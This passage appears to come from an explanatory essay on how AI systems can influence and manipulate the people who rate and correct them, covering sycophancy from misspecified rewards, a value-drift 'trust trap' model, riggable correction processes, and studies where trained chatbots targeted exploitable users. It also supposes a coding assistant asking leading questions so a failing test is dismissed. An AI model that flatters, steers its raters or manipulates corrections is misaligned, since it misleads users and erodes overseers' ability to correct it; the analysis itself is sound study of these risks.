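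This account is good evidence of a poor feedback signal. The implemented reward function moved away from the intended one, and the model became better at earning the wrong reward. The account is much weaker evidence that the model steered people in order to be rewarded. Showing that would require evidence that the model's answers changed what users wanted or how they judged it, and that training reinforced the answers because of that change. A user may give a thumbs-up because they already liked agreement or because the answer won them over, and the rating alone doesn't show which.

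AI systems may have influenced people even if the effect earned no reward. For example, an answer that fuels someone's anger counts as influence under the inaction test.

### Assistants that hold their users back

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* examines influence with no incentive behind it. In its model, each person has an assistant that keeps a picture of the person's values and pulls those values towards it. This influence is built into the model's equations, and the assistant doesn't plan or maximise anything.

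Let V be the person's values, M the assistant's picture of them, and E the values that would serve the person best in current conditions. For one person and one assistant,

rate of change of V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)
rate of change of M = λ(V − M)

α is the strength of the assistant's pull, w is how quickly the person adapts to conditions, and λ is how quickly the assistant updates its picture. The paper calls α "alignment strength", but notes that this use of the term is unusual and that α could equally be called a type of AI influence.

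If conditions change at a steady speed v, the person ends up trailing behind them by a constant distance of

v(α + λ) / (λw)

The assistant lags behind the person by a further v/λ. The table applies these formulas to the paper's default settings, v = 0.002, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05. The last column uses the paper's assumption that people rely on an assistant less as its picture of them becomes less accurate.

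| Assistant's pull (α) | Person's distance from the best values | Assistant's distance from the person | Chance that the person relies on the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 99.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 99.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 99.8% |

A stronger pull leaves people further behind without making the assistant seem less accurate, so they have no reason to stop using it. The paper calls this a trust trap. Sycophancy makes the trap harder to escape by hiding any remaining mismatch.

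The paper proves that under steady change, a stronger pull always increases the total error, so no fixed positive strength is best. With α at 0.5, the person's distance falls from 0.24 to 0.08 when λ is raised from 0.1 to 0.5, which makes the assistant update faster. In simulations of 1,000 people with assistants, a stronger pull also slowed recovery from sudden changes in conditions.

The damage grows if society's norms depend on what people currently value. The assistants then slow change in people's values, which in turn slows change in the norms, an effect the paper calls double stagnation.

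One proposed remedy is to weaken the assistant's pull whenever the person falls far behind E. But to measure that distance, the assistant must know which values would serve the person best. The paper acknowledges that a real system would need some substitute for this measurement, and that its model treats E as the right direction of change even though norms can change for the worse. If a society were abandoning human rights protections, an assistant that held people to their earlier values might protect those rights.

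### Being able to correct the reward

The GPT-4o rollback worked because people could still change the system after seeing what it did. Most people want to keep this ability, and they also want a system that can't gain by manipulating how people correct it. Armstrong and colleagues expect these two aims to conflict, because a process that people can correct while it runs will almost always be riggable.

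To see why, suppose the dinner company replaces reward function R with R′ if Alice complains. She has a 30% chance of complaining if the service doesn't flatter her, but only a 10% chance if it does. The expected reward function is 0.7R + 0.3R′ without flattery and 0.9R + 0.1R′ with it, so the process is riggable. It would be unriggable only if Alice were equally likely to complain whatever the service did, but then her complaints would be useless for correcting its conduct.

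The conflict disappears if the service treats her complaint only as evidence about a fixed fact, what she really wants. Suppose there is a 30% chance that she wants R′. Without flattery, she complains exactly when she wants R′. With flattery, she complains in only a third of those cases, so the chance of a complaint falls to 10%. A service that accounts for this still gives R′ a probability of 0.2/0.9, or about 22%, if she doesn't complain. Its average belief in R′ is 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 22% = 30%, the same as without flattery, so it can't expect flattery to shift its goal.

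Under this approach, Alice loses the final say. As in the off-switch game, a service that is already sure of the answer will ignore her, and one with a wrong model of her can misread her silence. The approach also doesn't account for a company that changes its mind, since there was no fixed fact about what it would later decide.

Designers must therefore decide whether the agent should treat a correction as a command or as evidence. Treating it as a command keeps people in control but gives the agent an incentive to manipulate the corrections they give. This incentive is weaker when corrections are treated as evidence, but only if the agent interprets them correctly. Compensating the agent for changes to its reward function only partly solves the problem, because it gives the agent no reason to keep the channel for corrections open.

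Developers currently avoid much of the problem by making corrections from outside the training process. A chatbot's training doesn't normally reward it for preventing next month's update. This protection could weaken if companies repeatedly choose between versions by how users respond to them. Such selection could favour versions that have made their users easier to please, even if no version was trained to do so. It resembles the outer loop in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues, though those experiments did not test this effect on chatbots.

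### What counts as asking a human

Treating answers as evidence also requires designers to specify which events count as answers. If an agent is supposed to learn what Alice would say if asked, designers have to define "asking" to exclude leading questions, threats and bribes, and "Alice" to exclude a stranger using her account, a program imitating her, or Alice after the agent has drugged her.

People settle these matters by common sense, but a formal rule has to cover them in advance, even for situations nobody has imagined. The definitions also can't depend on the agent's own judgement if training changes that judgement, because the agent might then gain by starting to count something easier as an answer.

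Current systems mostly avoid the question by accepting whatever feedback arrives through a particular channel. A thumbs-up counts as approval regardless of who clicks it or why. In the study by Williams and colleagues, language models played all the users, and the training algorithm treated their approval the same as a person's. Unlike a click, a written principle can state that an assistant should not manipulate people. But a model still has to identify which sentences are manipulative, and in the booking task the filtering model missed the subtler ones.

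### Do trained networks resemble the agents in the models?

The formal models assume agents that know a great deal. Armstrong and colleagues, for example, assume that their agent knows the causal graph and the relevant probabilities. A chatbot, by contrast, is a network that produces text. Nobody gives it a probability distribution over reward functions, and it may not contain anything like one. Training has adjusted it to give answers that scored well, and it receives no reward in ordinary use.

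Some of the evidence supports this objection. When Williams and colleagues had their trained models write out their reasoning, the models nearly always justified harmful answers by appealing to the user's well-being and rarely stated a harmful motive. This doesn't settle what caused the answers, since written reasoning can misrepresent how a model reached its output. Williams and colleagues also trained models over conversations of up to ten steps, which should have made more kinds of influence worthwhile. Harmful behaviour did not increase significantly, apparently because the training was too unstable to find better strategies.

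The experiments by Krueger and colleagues show that predictions based on incentives can fail in both directions. Weak recommenders did not exploit an incentive that was present, and the Q-learning agents cooperated even though an agent concerned only with its current reward had no reason to.

However, several of the failures don't require an agent that understands its situation. The Q-learning agents on the career grid learned to avoid asking their parents through trial and error alone. The chatbots learned to single out exploitable users through a method that only reinforces highly rated answers. Williams and colleagues expect better training methods to make manipulation more effective, because the cause is imperfect feedback, not a weakness in the algorithm.

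The models can reasonably be treated as descriptions of what training rewards, rather than of what a network wants. On this reading, if a learning process is riggable, training will favour steering it if the system ever finds a way to do so. Whether and how soon that happens depends on how widely the system explores, how far ahead its training assigns credit, and what it can learn about the people who rate it.

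The models apply more literally when an assistant has to work out its task as it goes. Suppose a programming assistant can ask its user whether a failing test matters, and its training rewards it for completing the task as the user finally defines it. Like the child who can choose which parent to ask, it could earn more reward by asking in a way that invites the answer "no". This requires no retraining between the question and the reward, and no lasting change to the user.
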